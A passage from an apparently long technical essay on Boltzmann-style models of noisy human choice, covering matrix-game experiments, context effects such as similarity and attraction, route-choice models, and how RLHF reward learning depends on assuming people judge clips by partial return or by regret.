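$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta[EU(A) - EU(B)]}}$$

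EU is the payoff the player expects from an action, given her beliefs about the opponent.

Suppose the row player is at level 1 and β is 0.1 per point. She thinks C and D are equally likely, so she expects 23.5 points from A and 24.5 from B. The formula gives her a 52% chance of choosing B.

A level-2 row player first works out what a level-1 column player would do. The level-1 player expects 11 points from C and 4.5 from D, and at β = 0.1 chooses C 66% of the time. Against that opponent, the row player expects 21.5 points from A and 27.5 from B, and so chooses B 65% of the time.

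In a quantal response equilibrium, each player has correct beliefs about the other's choice probabilities and responds to them noisily. In equilibrium at β = 0.1, the row player chooses B 62% of the time and the column player chooses C 62% of the time.

A level-1 row player with β = 0.5 also chooses B 62% of the time. If 62% of row players chose B, their choices in this game could not show whether people think one step ahead with little noise or anticipate each other correctly with a lot of noise. The column players' choices would help, because the level-1 model with β = 0.5 predicts that 96% of them will choose C.

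Attitudes to risk can also change the prediction. B pays 34 or 15, a wider spread than A's 30 or 17. Zhu and colleagues use the utility function *U*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−α*x*))/α, where a larger α means more risk aversion. At α = 0.05, a level-1 player values A at 13.49 and B at 13.45, and so slightly prefers A.

### An experiment with 2,416 games

Earlier comparisons of these models used far fewer games. Zhu and colleagues generated 1,208 games with payoffs between 1 and 50 points and had people play both roles, which gave 2,416 decision problems. They kept only games with an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. They also included fewer games in which one action is at least as good as the other whatever the opponent does, because these made up 87.5% of the possible types and would otherwise have filled most of the data set.

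Of the 4,900 people recruited in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, 4,673 finished. Each played 20 different games, making 93,460 decisions in total. They faced a new opponent in each game and saw no results until the end, so the data show how people play a game for the first time. Participants earned $2.00 plus one cent for each point they scored in one randomly chosen game.

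Zhu and colleagues fitted each model to most of the games and tested it on games left out of the fitting, repeating this ten times with different splits. They measured completeness on a scale from random guessing (0%) to a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs (100%). The figures below are from the study's 2024 preprint.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
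| Level 1, quantal response, risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, quantal response, risk aversion, separate β for the opponent | 86% |
| Level 1, risk aversion, β set game by game | 91% |
| Level 2, risk aversion, both β values set game by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, risk aversion, with the mixture and both β values set game by game | 97% |

The journal version reports 22% completeness for Nash equilibrium, which is generous because it is based on R² alone. R² here measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the observed shares. For the other models, completeness averages a score based on R² and one based on squared error. The squared error of Nash equilibrium was 0.1625, worse than the 0.0875 for random guessing. The theory often identifies the more popular action, but it predicts near-certainty where people are divided.

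The ceiling is also slightly too low, because the neural network is not a perfect predictor. About 39 people played each side of each game, so chance should produce a squared error of roughly 0.004, while the network's was 0.0073. If 0.004 is used as the ceiling instead, the level-1 model is about 79% complete and the best model about 94%, on squared error alone. Most of the gap between the two models remains after this correction.

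### Noise that varies from game to game

The level-1 model in the second row of the table uses one β for all games. Zhu and colleagues got from 82% to 91% by replacing that β with a neural network that takes in a game's payoffs and outputs a β for that game, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. As long as β is positive, the model still always predicts that more than half of players will choose the action with the higher expected utility, so the network can change only the size of that majority.

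The best model also lets the mixture of reasoning levels vary from game to game, but fixing everyone at level 2 and varying only the noise terms still gives 96% completeness, one point below the best. If people reasoned deeply in some games and shallowly in others, fixing the level should have lowered completeness by more. Games seem to differ mainly in how reliably people find the better action, given what they believe.

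Zhu and colleagues' level-2 model has two noise terms, the player's own β and the β she attributes to her opponent. They conclude that variation in the player's own β matters more. Completeness is 94% when only that term varies and 74% when only the opponent's does. The 74% is odd because a model with both terms fixed reaches 86%, which the more flexible model could in principle have matched. The network probably settled on a poor solution in training, so the gap between 94% and 74% exaggerates the difference. Adding variation in the opponent's β to the 94% model raises completeness by only two points, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

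The choices themselves also show that β varies. Zhu and colleagues divided the games into two halves by complexity and plotted the share of people choosing A against the difference in expected utility between A and B. At the same difference, choices in the more complex games were closer to 50–50. Earlier work on gambles had suggested that the parameters of choice models depend on the problem.

### What makes a game hard

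A neural network that outputs β doesn't explain why choices are noisier in one game than in another. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for a short list of game features that predict the network's β, using a regression that drops features with little predictive value. Their complexity index is the weighted sum of the remaining features.

One of the features is excess dissimilarity, which measures how much a player has to trade off. In the example game, A is worse than B by 17 points if the opponent chooses C and better by 15 if the opponent chooses D. Against a random opponent, the average size of this gap is 16 points, but the expected payoffs of A and B differ by only 1, so the excess dissimilarity is 15. If one action were better in both columns, the excess would be zero and the player would face no trade-off.

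Noise also rises with the number of steps of reasoning needed to choose an action, and with the size and variance of the player's own payoffs. It falls sharply when one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff. The example game has no such equilibrium, because the row player's payoff is highest at (B, C) and the column player's is highest at (A, C).

Inequality, the player's highest possible payoff minus the opponent's, has the largest weight in the index. Zhu and colleagues expected games to be harder when the players' positions differ, because it is then harder to see the game from the opponent's position. But some people may care about fairness and give up points when they stand to win more than their opponent. A model that counts only a player's own payoff would treat such a choice as a mistake and lower β to account for it. Part of what the index measures as complexity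 could therefore be an error in the reward function.

The index accounts for only about a third of the variation in the network's β between games (R² = 0.33). For two of its seven features, the relationship with noise was also the opposite of the preprint's prediction. Larger maximum payoffs were expected to make games easier but went with more noise, and asymmetric payoffs went with slightly less.

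To test the index, Zhu and colleagues ran a preregistered second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants. After each choice, participants used a slider to show how certain they were that it was their best decision. Higher complexity correlated with longer response times (0.23) and greater uncertainty (0.24).

These correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that the index accounts for about 5% of the variation between games in response time and 6% of the variation in stated uncertainty. Averages over about 40 people are imprecise, which pushes correlations towards zero, so the true relationships may be somewhat stronger. Even so, the index leaves out most of what makes people slow or unsure in a game.

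The same experiment gives stronger evidence that β varies. Models fitted to the first experiment predicted choices in the new games without refitting. The level-1 model had a squared error of 0.0203 with a fixed β and 0.0128 when β varied with the payoffs. The mixture model's error was 0.0081. What the network learned about noise also applied to new games and new people, although both groups of players came from the same website and the same program generated both sets of games.

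### Earlier experiments and the scale of β

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared the same families of models on ten published data sets, which together cover 142 games and 13,863 choices. Most of the games had three actions per player. Like Zhu and colleagues, they tested each model only on games it had not been fitted to.

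Nash equilibrium did so badly that it had to be modified before it could be scored. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to some action that people chose, so the data were impossible under the unmodified theory. The modified version added a chance that a player picks at random, with the size of that chance fitted to the data. In the best fit, random choice made up well over half of the prediction.

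Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people make errors less often when the errors would lose them more payoff, but that they reason without limit. The basic level-k model assumes that people reason for only a step or two, and that their errors don't depend on how much payoff they would lose. In the comparison, each model did better on some data sets and worse on others. Quantal level-k, which combines the two ideas, predicted best overall. This suggests that noise and shallow reasoning are separate facts about people, and that accounting for one doesn't account for the other.

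The fitted model put 32% of players at level 0 (choosing at random), 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Many researchers assume that hardly anyone is at level 0. The 32% is close to the 28% of online workers who appeared to guess in the re-analysis of the gambling data.

The quantal level-k model also seemed to show that people underestimate how reliably others choose the better option. Level-1 players had a β of 0.16, but level-2 players acted as if level-1 players had a β of 0.05. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap, with an average β of 9.28 for people's own choices and 1.09 for what they assumed about opponents. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected another explanation, because a level-2 player who expects a mix of level-1 and random opponents would behave much like one who expects only very noisy level-1 opponents. They built a model in which players expect a realistic mixture of lower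 levels and know the true β. It predicted better, with two parameters instead of five. The apparent underestimation may therefore come from the quantal level-k model's assumption that players expect all their opponents to be exactly one level below them.

In the ten pooled experiments, one point was worth about 1 cent on average in some and 10 cents in another, so the same β per point would imply very different sensitivity to money. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore converted all payoffs to expected cents before fitting. This assumes that people respond to money. If they respond to the numbers on the screen instead, the conversion makes β appear to differ between experiments when it doesn't.

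Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, so a fixed β implies that people play more accurately when the same game has larger payoffs. In Zhu and colleagues' data, β was lower in games with large payoffs, which offsets at least some of this effect. Some of the variation in β between games may reflect people comparing payoffs in relative terms, and have little to do with how hard the game is.

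### Whether quantal response can fit anything

Economists often judge quantal response equilibrium by fitting it to the choices in one game and checking how closely it matches. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved that, unless the errors are restricted, the model can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any two-player matrix game, so a close match may be no evidence for the model.

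A small example shows how their proof works. Suppose that, given how column players behave, B is worth 6 points more than A, yet 90% of row players choose A. Assume that a row player overestimates A by 7 points with probability 0.9 and underestimates it by 63 points with probability 0.1. The average error is zero, since 0.9 × 7 equals 0.1 × 63. But A looks 1 point better than B nine times out of ten, so the model predicts the 90% observed. The same construction works for the column player. Requiring the errors for both actions to follow the same distribution doesn't rule out such constructions if the errors can be correlated.

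The Boltzmann formula prevents this trick because it fixes the shape of the errors and leaves only β free. How much behavior it rules out depends on the game. In a 2×2 game where each player has a separate β, some β fits any case where players choose the better action between 50% and 100% of the time, so the model could be refuted only if they chose the worse action most of the time. According to the paper's 2007 manuscript, the formula can be much more restrictive when there are three or more actions or when both players must share one β. In one earlier study it cites, quantal response equilibrium with a shared β failed to fit asymmetric 2×2 games, and the experimenters proposed giving each player a separate β.

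In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) replied to an earlier draft. They accepted that errors need restrictions and proposed restricting choice probabilities directly. Players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones, and they must choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises while the others stay the same. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues later developed a version that does not depend on a particular formula for the errors.

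Haile and colleagues themselves recommend testing several games with the same distribution of errors. Predicting unseen games with a fixed β does this, since nothing can be adjusted after the new choices come in. The fixed-β model reached 82% on the held-out games, which it would not have done if the Boltzmann formula fitted well only because researchers picked a new β for each game.

Results from the models with a variable β need more careful interpretation, because letting the errors change from game to game gives the models the freedom that Haile and colleagues warn about. However, the network sets each β from the payoffs alone, without data on choices in that game, so its success on the 500 new games is hard to explain as fitting after the fact. That success doesn't show what β measures, which could be difficulty, fairness or the size of the payoffs.

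The 2007 manuscript also lists earlier attempts to use one error distribution across games. A single distribution worked in an experiment with different versions of the "traveller's dilemma", a game in which two players each name a price and the player with the lower price earns a bonus. In two other studies, a single distribution was rejected or predicted poorly. Those results fit the finding that β varies, and the manuscript mentions payoff scale as a suspected cause.

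### Averages over people and games with more actions

Zhu and colleagues modelled the share of people who chose each action and did not estimate differences between people. This can make β look more variable than it is. Suppose a third of players always guess and the rest have β = 1. When the better action is worth 1 point more, 65% of the group choose it, which corresponds to a group β of 0.64. When it is worth 5 points more, 83% choose it, which corresponds to a group β of 0.32, even though no individual's β has changed.

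Comparing complex and simple games at the same difference in expected utility partly guards against this, since a constant share of guessers would affect both halves equally. It can't rule out that some people find certain games hard and others don't. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that once a model predicts nearly as well as its inputs allow, a better formula with the same inputs can hardly improve it. At 97%, the payoffs can explain little more, and further progress would need information about the players. With only 20 choices per person, each in a different game, estimates of an individual's β would be rough.

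Every payoff in the games was a gain, so the experiment didn't test how people choose when they could lose. The largest possible bonus was 50 cents, and since only one of the 20 games counted, giving up 10 expected points in a game cost a player half a cent on average. People might be less noisy with more at stake. The experiment also left out games like matching pennies, in which each player's only good strategy is to be unpredictable.

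The fixed-β models do less well in games with three actions. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* reports results for 466 games with three actions per player, where a level-1 model with Boltzmann noise was 72.7% complete. A cognitive hierarchy model, in which people reason to different depths and always choose the best reply to their beliefs, reached only 43.6%. Adding Boltzmann noise to the cognitive hierarchy model raised it to 72.9%, so deeper reasoning added almost nothing once the model had noise. But in Wright and Leyton-Brown's data, a model with a second level predicted clearly better than one that stopped at level 1. The choice of games may explain the disagreement.

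Even with three actions, such data do not directly test independence of irrelevant alternatives. That would require adding or removing an action while everything else stays the same, which is difficult in a game because the opponent may change her behaviour in response. Haile and colleagues suggest using games in which the opponent's payoffs don't depend on what the player does. The opponent then has no reason to react when the player loses an action, so the expected payoffs of the player's other actions stay the same. Under the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, the odds between those actions should not change.

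## Choices among routes that resemble each other

A person can walk across a town or reach for a cup in countless ways, many of them nearly identical. Boltzmann rationality treats each one as a separate option, so it makes the same mistake here as with the red and yellow buses.

Suppose a music lover picks a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over a recording of the Debussy quartet 60% of the time. A shop then adds a second recording of the symphony, with the same orchestra and a different conductor, which she likes exactly as much as the first. The Boltzmann weights were 3 and 2 and are now 3, 3 and 2, so the formula predicts that she will choose Debussy 25% of the time instead of 40%. It seems more likely that she will still choose Debussy 40% of the time and split the other 60% between the two Beethovens, which would make Debussy her most frequent choice.

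According to *Extending the bounds of rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), the music lover was Debreu's original example, and the version with buses is a later adaptation. The paper distinguishes two forms of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The strong form, Luce's axiom, requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are added. The weak form requires only that the more popular of the two stays more popular. The music lover's choices violate both forms.

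### What experiments with a few options found

Psychologists call the pattern in Debreu's example the similarity effect, because a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. They have found two other effects that the formula can't produce.

In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when a new option makes it look moderate. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which people choosing between a cheap, low-quality camera and a mid-range one split about evenly. When a second group could also choose an expensive, high-quality camera, about half took the mid-range one and a quarter took each of the others. The odds of choosing the mid-range camera over the cheap one rose from about even to about 2 to 1.

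The attraction effect is even harder to explain. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate it with a 6-pound laptop that has a 15-inch display and a 3-pound laptop that has a 13-inch display. Adding a 3.5-pound laptop with a 13-inch display makes people more likely to buy the 3-pound one. Hardly anyone should want the new laptop, but it makes the 3-pound one look good. Models that give each option a fixed value plus random noise can't produce this effect, even if the noise of similar options is correlated, because in these models a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. Experimenters have found the effect with gambles, consumer products, job applicants and political candidates. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, participants picked such inferior gambles in only 2% of trials, yet including these gambles shifted choices between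 the other two.

Violations also occur when people see only two options at a time. In a 1985 experiment that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, participants chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid zero on average, but one had a standard deviation of 5 cents and the other 50 cents. Against a sure loss of 1 cent, people chose the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk gamble 56% of the time. Against a sure gain of 1 cent, they chose them 30% and 50% of the time. The low-risk gamble was therefore chosen more often than the high-risk one in the first comparison and less often in the second, which is impossible if each gamble has one value and β is fixed. One explanation is that a 1-cent advantage is hard to notice when payouts vary by 50 cents, so choices stay close to even. In Boltzmann terms, β is lower for the high-risk gamble, as it was in complex matrix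 games.

The size of these effects is less certain than their existence. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) identifies pitfalls in a measure that researchers often use for all three effects. Rieskamp and colleagues expect fewer violations when all the options are about equally similar and equally easy to tell apart, though they consider this unusual.

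### Dividing by the number of similar routes

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues wanted a model of human movement that handles near-copies. They started from a rule by Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then chooses among the options that have it. The music lover would first decide between Beethoven and Debussy, and only then between conductors. Routes rarely share an attribute exactly, so Bobu and colleagues replaced shared attributes with a degree of similarity. Their model is called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". For a finite list of routes, it is:

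$$P(\tau) \propto \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau, \tau')}$$

The numerator is the usual Boltzmann weight. The denominator adds up the similarity *s* between the route τ and every route on the list, including τ itself, so it measures how much τ resembles the routes on the list overall. If three routes are identical and unlike all others, the denominator divides each one's weight by three, so together they count as one option.

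Similarity depends on features of the routes, such as their length or distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. The width of the curve, σ, determines what counts as close. If identical routes have a similarity of 1, two routes one σ apart have a similarity of 0.61. The model then divides each route's weight by 1.61, so the pair counts as about 1.24 options. At three σ apart, they count as almost two. Bobu and colleagues set σ automatically from the spread of the available routes, without using any human choices.

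LESS addresses the similarity effect but predicts the attraction effect less accurately than Boltzmann rationality does. Suppose buyers split evenly between the two original laptops, and the 3.5-pound laptop is so unattractive that nobody buys it. Boltzmann rationality predicts that the split will stay even. If LESS treats the 3.5-pound laptop as a near-copy of the 3-pound one, it counts the 3-pound laptop half as much and predicts that its share will fall to about a third. In experiments, the share rises. The same error could occur with routes when a good path has a similar but worse one beside it.

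### The experiment on a grid

To compare the two models, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person one of two maps. Each map was a grid with a start, a goal and an obstacle in the middle. They asked participants to find a short path that avoided the obstacle.

The control map had left and right routes that mirrored each other and crossed the same number of tiles. It also had a longer route through the obstacle, to check that participants had followed the instructions. The test map added two routes on the right, with the same colour, number of turns and number of tiles as the original right route. Three people failed the check, which left 40 in the control group and 37 in the test group.

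The control group's choices stand in for the unknown reward. In that group, 47.5% went left, or 19 people against 21, so λ, the ratio of left to right choices, is 0.905. The Boltzmann prediction for the test group is:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 3} = \frac{0.905}{3.905} \approx 23\%$$

For LESS, Bobu and colleagues treated the three right routes as full copies of one another and the left route as unlike any of them. Each right route's weight is then divided by three:

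$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 3 \cdot \frac{1}{3}} = \frac{0.905}{1.905} = 47.5\%$$

In the test group, 15 of the 37 people (41%) went left. This share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (χ² = 6.27, *p* < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, *p* = 0.4).

### How much 77 choices can show

With 37 people, the margin of error around 41% is about 16 percentage points, so the true share could be from 25% to 56%. That range includes the LESS prediction and narrowly excludes the Boltzmann one. But the chi-square test treats the predictions as exact, although they depend on the choices of only 40 people in the control group. The true share in that group could be from 32% to 63%, which would put the Boltzmann prediction between 14% and 36%. If we include the error in both groups, the difference from Boltzmann rationality has a *p*-value of about 0.08,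 which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The choices are still about four times as likely under LESS as under Boltzmann rationality, which is modest evidence for LESS.

Both models also predicted that people who went right would split evenly among the three routes there, but these people somewhat preferred the one that ran furthest along the right-hand edge. If that preference were strong enough to double the route's weight, the LESS prediction for the left route would fall to 40%, very close to the observed share, and the Boltzmann prediction would fall to 18%. This adjustment is weak evidence because it was made after seeing the data, but it suggests that the uneven choices on the right don't explain why Boltzmann rationality predicted poorly.

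A more serious difficulty is that people may have different preferences. Suppose half of them prefer the left side by 2 and half prefer the right side by 2, and everyone follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. In the control group, 50% go left. With three routes on the right, 71% of those who prefer the left still go left, as do 4% of those who prefer the right, which makes 38% overall. That is about as close to the observed 41% as the LESS prediction is, and it requires no discount for similarity. Rieskamp and colleagues explain that "mixed logit" models use differences in taste in this way to produce similarity effects. Since each participant made only one choice, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The result does count against a Boltzmann model that gives everyone the same reward function, as programs that pool data from many people often do.

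The experiment also used a single layout, and Bobu and colleagues set the similarities by hand. So it tested whether people group similar routes, but not the bell curve or the method for choosing σ. Asking each person to choose routes on many maps, with the added routes at different distances from the original, would test both.

### Learning from movements of a robot arm

The choice of model also affects how much an observer learns from a single walk. Suppose the test map has one left route and three right ones, and the observer thinks a person is equally likely to prefer the left by 1 or the right by 1. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, a walk on the left gives odds of 4.4 to 1 for a left preference, but a walk on the right gives odds of only 1.7 to 1 for a right preference. Under LESS, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in both cases. If people do group similar routes, an observer who uses the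 Boltzmann model learns too little from choices in crowded regions and too much from choices in sparse ones.

Bobu and colleagues checked this in simulations with eight reward functions and 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model. Inference was more accurate with whichever model had generated the demonstrations, so the choice of model matters. But simulated demonstrations can't show which model better describes people's choices.

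They then asked 12 people from their campus to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. Depending on the task, participants had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a program can't add up the weights of all the alternatives and has to use a random sample of them. By chance, a sample may contain many or few movements like the person's own.

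For each task, Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 movements, and measured how much the inferred preferences changed from sample to sample. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than Boltzmann inference with samples of 10, 30 and 100 movements, but the models did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar advantage for LESS. In the task about the participants' own bodies, the models differed significantly only at 1,000. When the program combined the demonstrations of all 12 people, Boltzmann inference was more consistent.

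A program that always inferred the same preference would be perfectly consistent but usually wrong, so consistency does not establish accuracy. The results could not be checked against a true reward function, because the instructions told participants what to aim for but not how much to care about it compared with moving efficiently. Bobu and colleagues suspect that Boltzmann inference was consistent in the combined data because a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated it every time. They leave open whether the combined LESS results were less accurate or just more variable.

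### Routes on real roads

Transport researchers encountered the same problem long before roboticists did. Their usual correction, path size logit, adds a term to each route's utility to account for how much the route overlaps with others, as *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) explains. A route's weight is the exponential of its utility, so adding this term multiplies the weight by a factor, much like the division in LESS.

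Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, show that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to a transport model called recursive logit, which assumes independent errors. They consider it crucial for accurate prediction to allow for correlation between routes that share unobserved attributes, but models that do so can take much longer to fit. In a study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links, fitting recursive logit took one hour, while fitting a nested version with correlated errors and one more parameter took 336 hours.

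In *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015) found that the nested model fitted trips on a real network significantly better than recursive logit did. In cross-validation, it also better predicted trips left out of the fitting. Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) used GPS records from the Swedish city of Borlänge to test a model that allowed correlated errors between routes along the same main roads. It fitted significantly better than both plain logit and path size logit. These data sets record real journeys, unlike the grid experiment, but the researchers had to estimate the rewards from the same trips. Part of the improvement could come from road features that they didn't measure.

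Overlap doesn't always make a route less popular. In 3,045 cycling trips through central Amsterdam, Ton, Cats and colleagues found that cyclists were more likely to choose overlapping routes, other things being equal. The researchers took the alternative routes from trips in the data, so overlap may partly reflect which streets cyclists liked for other reasons. Hoogendoorn-Lanser and Bovy (2007), in *Modeling Overlap in Multimodal Route Choice*, found that travellers disliked overlap near home and their destination but liked it on the train part of the trip. Sharing a train line with other routes may help by letting people change plans on the way. For urban public transport, Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of overlap in multi-modal urban transit route choice*, describe earlier research as inconclusive. A model that always penalises similarity, as LESS does, would mispredict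 some of these trips.

Path size logit assumes people choose from a list of routes that the researcher draws up, and recursive logit in effect assumes they compare every possible route. People may consider only a few. Cundy and Filan tested this with Wikispeedia, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. In their model, players choose between single clicks and familiar sub-routes to about 150 common pages, such as "United States" or "Europe". The program used the first part of a player's path to pick between the true target and another page equally far away. Including the sub-routes raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%. Players who think in sub-routes never compare most of the possible paths, so near-copies among those paths can't lower the probability of any other path.

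### Near-copies in preference data

Similar options can distort a learned reward function even when people see only two at a time. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study programs that use the Bradley–Terry model to learn a single reward function from many people's comparisons of written answers. If everyone has the same reward function and there are enough comparisons, near-copies of an answer do not distort the learned function. If people disagree, the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, and near-copies change that average.

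Suppose people prefer answer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 85% of the time. The average win rate is 60% for X and 62.5% for Y, so Y ranks first. Now add a copy of X, which ties with X and does as well as X against Y and Z. The average falls to 56.7% for X and 55% for Y, so X now ranks first even though people's preferences haven't changed.

Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and they prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the learned rewards. In a case study with descriptions of Paris, near-copies changed the topic that the standard method rated highest from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed about the same. A language model wrote the descriptions and also simulated the people judging them, so the case study shows how the two methods respond to near-copies but provides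 no evidence about human choices.

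## Judgements about which behaviour is better

People can often tell which of two drivers is better without being good drivers themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. People compare pairs of answers or short clips of behaviour, a program looks for a reward function that explains their choices, and a system learns to act in ways that earn this reward.

To connect choices with rewards, the program usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If *f* is the quality a person looks for in a clip, the probability that she prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is:

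$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta f(1)}}{e^{\beta f(1)} + e^{\beta f(2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta[f(1) - f(2)]}}$$

The program computes *f* for every clip under a candidate reward function, compares the predicted probabilities with people's choices, and adjusts the reward function to minimize the cross-entropy. The β that fits people's comparisons may not fit their demonstrations.

The formula models human judgement, and it can be wrong even when people judge carefully. If the program uses the wrong *f*, it can infer the wrong reward from someone who never makes a mistake by her own standard.

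### Two standards for judging a clip

Most research on RLHF assumes that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. When every action has a certain outcome, regret is:

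$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - [\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})]$$

*V*\* is the most reward anyone could still collect from a position. Regret is zero if every move in the clip was the best available. The regret model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with *f* equal to minus the regret, so both models have the same kind of noise.

Suppose a delivery van is four moves from a destination worth 50 points. The route that loses the fewest points crosses three cells of brick road, which lose 2 points each. Ordinary road loses 1 point per cell. In clip A, the van drives over the three brick cells and stops next to the destination. In clip B, it drives three cells along an ordinary road in the opposite direction.

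| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −6 | −3 |
| Most it can still collect | 50 | 41 |
| Total | 44 | 38 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

At β = 0.3, the partial return model predicts that 71% of people will prefer clip B, and the regret model predicts that 86% will prefer clip A. Suppose a careful person always chooses A because it brings the van closer to its destination. A program that assumes partial return and gives each road surface one reward must then conclude that brick has a higher reward than ordinary road, when its reward is actually lower.

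The models make the same prediction if two clips start in the same place, both run to the end of the task, and the outcome of each action is certain. The choice of model therefore matters mainly for clips cut from the middle of a task.

### When careful judges reveal too little

The partial return model can also fail to identify the reward even when it describes people correctly. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives either a prize or −10, with equal chances. The risky action is better only if the prize is more than 10. A person who compares partial returns without error will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from her choices which action is better.

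Random errors would solve this problem. At β = 0.1, she would prefer the winning clip to the safe one 71% of the time if the prize was 9 and 75% if it was 11, so a program with enough data could work out the prize from her error rate. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on a precise form of error an undesirable crutch. A person who judges by regret reveals the answer without making errors, because she prefers the risky action, whether it wins or loses, when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9.

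Adding a constant to the reward of every move also doesn't change comparisons by partial return, as long as both clips have the same number of moves. But it can change which behaviour is best. A van that loses a dollar with each move should hurry to its destination, while one that gains a dollar should stay on the road forever. Knox and colleagues prove that regret does not have these problems, given unlimited comparisons of every possible pair.

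### What people compared in the delivery task

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van on practice maps. They stated the rewards in dollars and told participants that the goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the task. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips from a map of 10 by 10 cells.

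Knox and colleagues removed 58 of the 143 participants who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 made 1,812 judgements. The table shows how well each model predicted judgements left out of the fitting, given the true rewards and a fitted β.

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.693 |
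| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate weights for partial return, start and end | 0.548 |

Regret predicted people's judgements clearly better than partial return did. The last model fits a weight to each part of the regret formula. With the weight of partial return set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of the end position and −0.53 for the value of the start position. These would be 1 and −1 under the regret model, and both would be 0 under the partial return model. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what it had earned, but only about half as much about where it had started.

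None of the models predicted individual judgements well. A cross-entropy of 0.573 means that the model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. Some of this error was unavoidable, because participants could answer that two clips were equally good. The Bradley–Terry formula gives ties no probability, so Knox and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each clip. Each tie therefore adds at least 0.693 to the total cross-entropy, whatever the model predicts.

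In the delivery experiment, adding a constant rate of random answers did not improve any of the models. In the choices13k gambling data, more than a quarter of participants seemed to guess. The difference may come from the delivery experiment's strict screening, which removed about two-thirds of participants.

The size of the regret model's advantage also depends on the choice of clips. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the comparison more sensitive, but the advantage would probably be smaller on pairs drawn at random. All the judgements came from a single map.

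### From judgements to learned rewards

Knox and colleagues next hid the true rewards from a program and had it learn them from the judgements. They scored each learned reward function by how well a van following it would do under the true rewards, and called the result near-optimal if the van's score was at least 90% of the way from that of random driving to that of the best possible driving. Both models always reached this level with about 180 judgements or more. With 18 to 90 judgements, the regret model reached it more often.

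This comparison gave the partial return model an advantage. With only the clips from the first round of data collection, the partial return model always did worse than random driving, while the regret model was always near-optimal. Knox and colleagues then collected a second round solely to help the partial return model. It included pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other, which make it possible to tell whether each move is penalised or rewarded.

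*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. If the program can give every action in every place its own reward, it learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available there. The mistake can be harmless on the same map, because the best action scores zero and all others score below zero, so a van that maximises these scores still drives well. But the scores would not carry over to another map. Unlike the penalty for driving on brick, which is the same on every map, the score for turning left at a particular corner depends on where the destination is.

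### Changing people to fit the model

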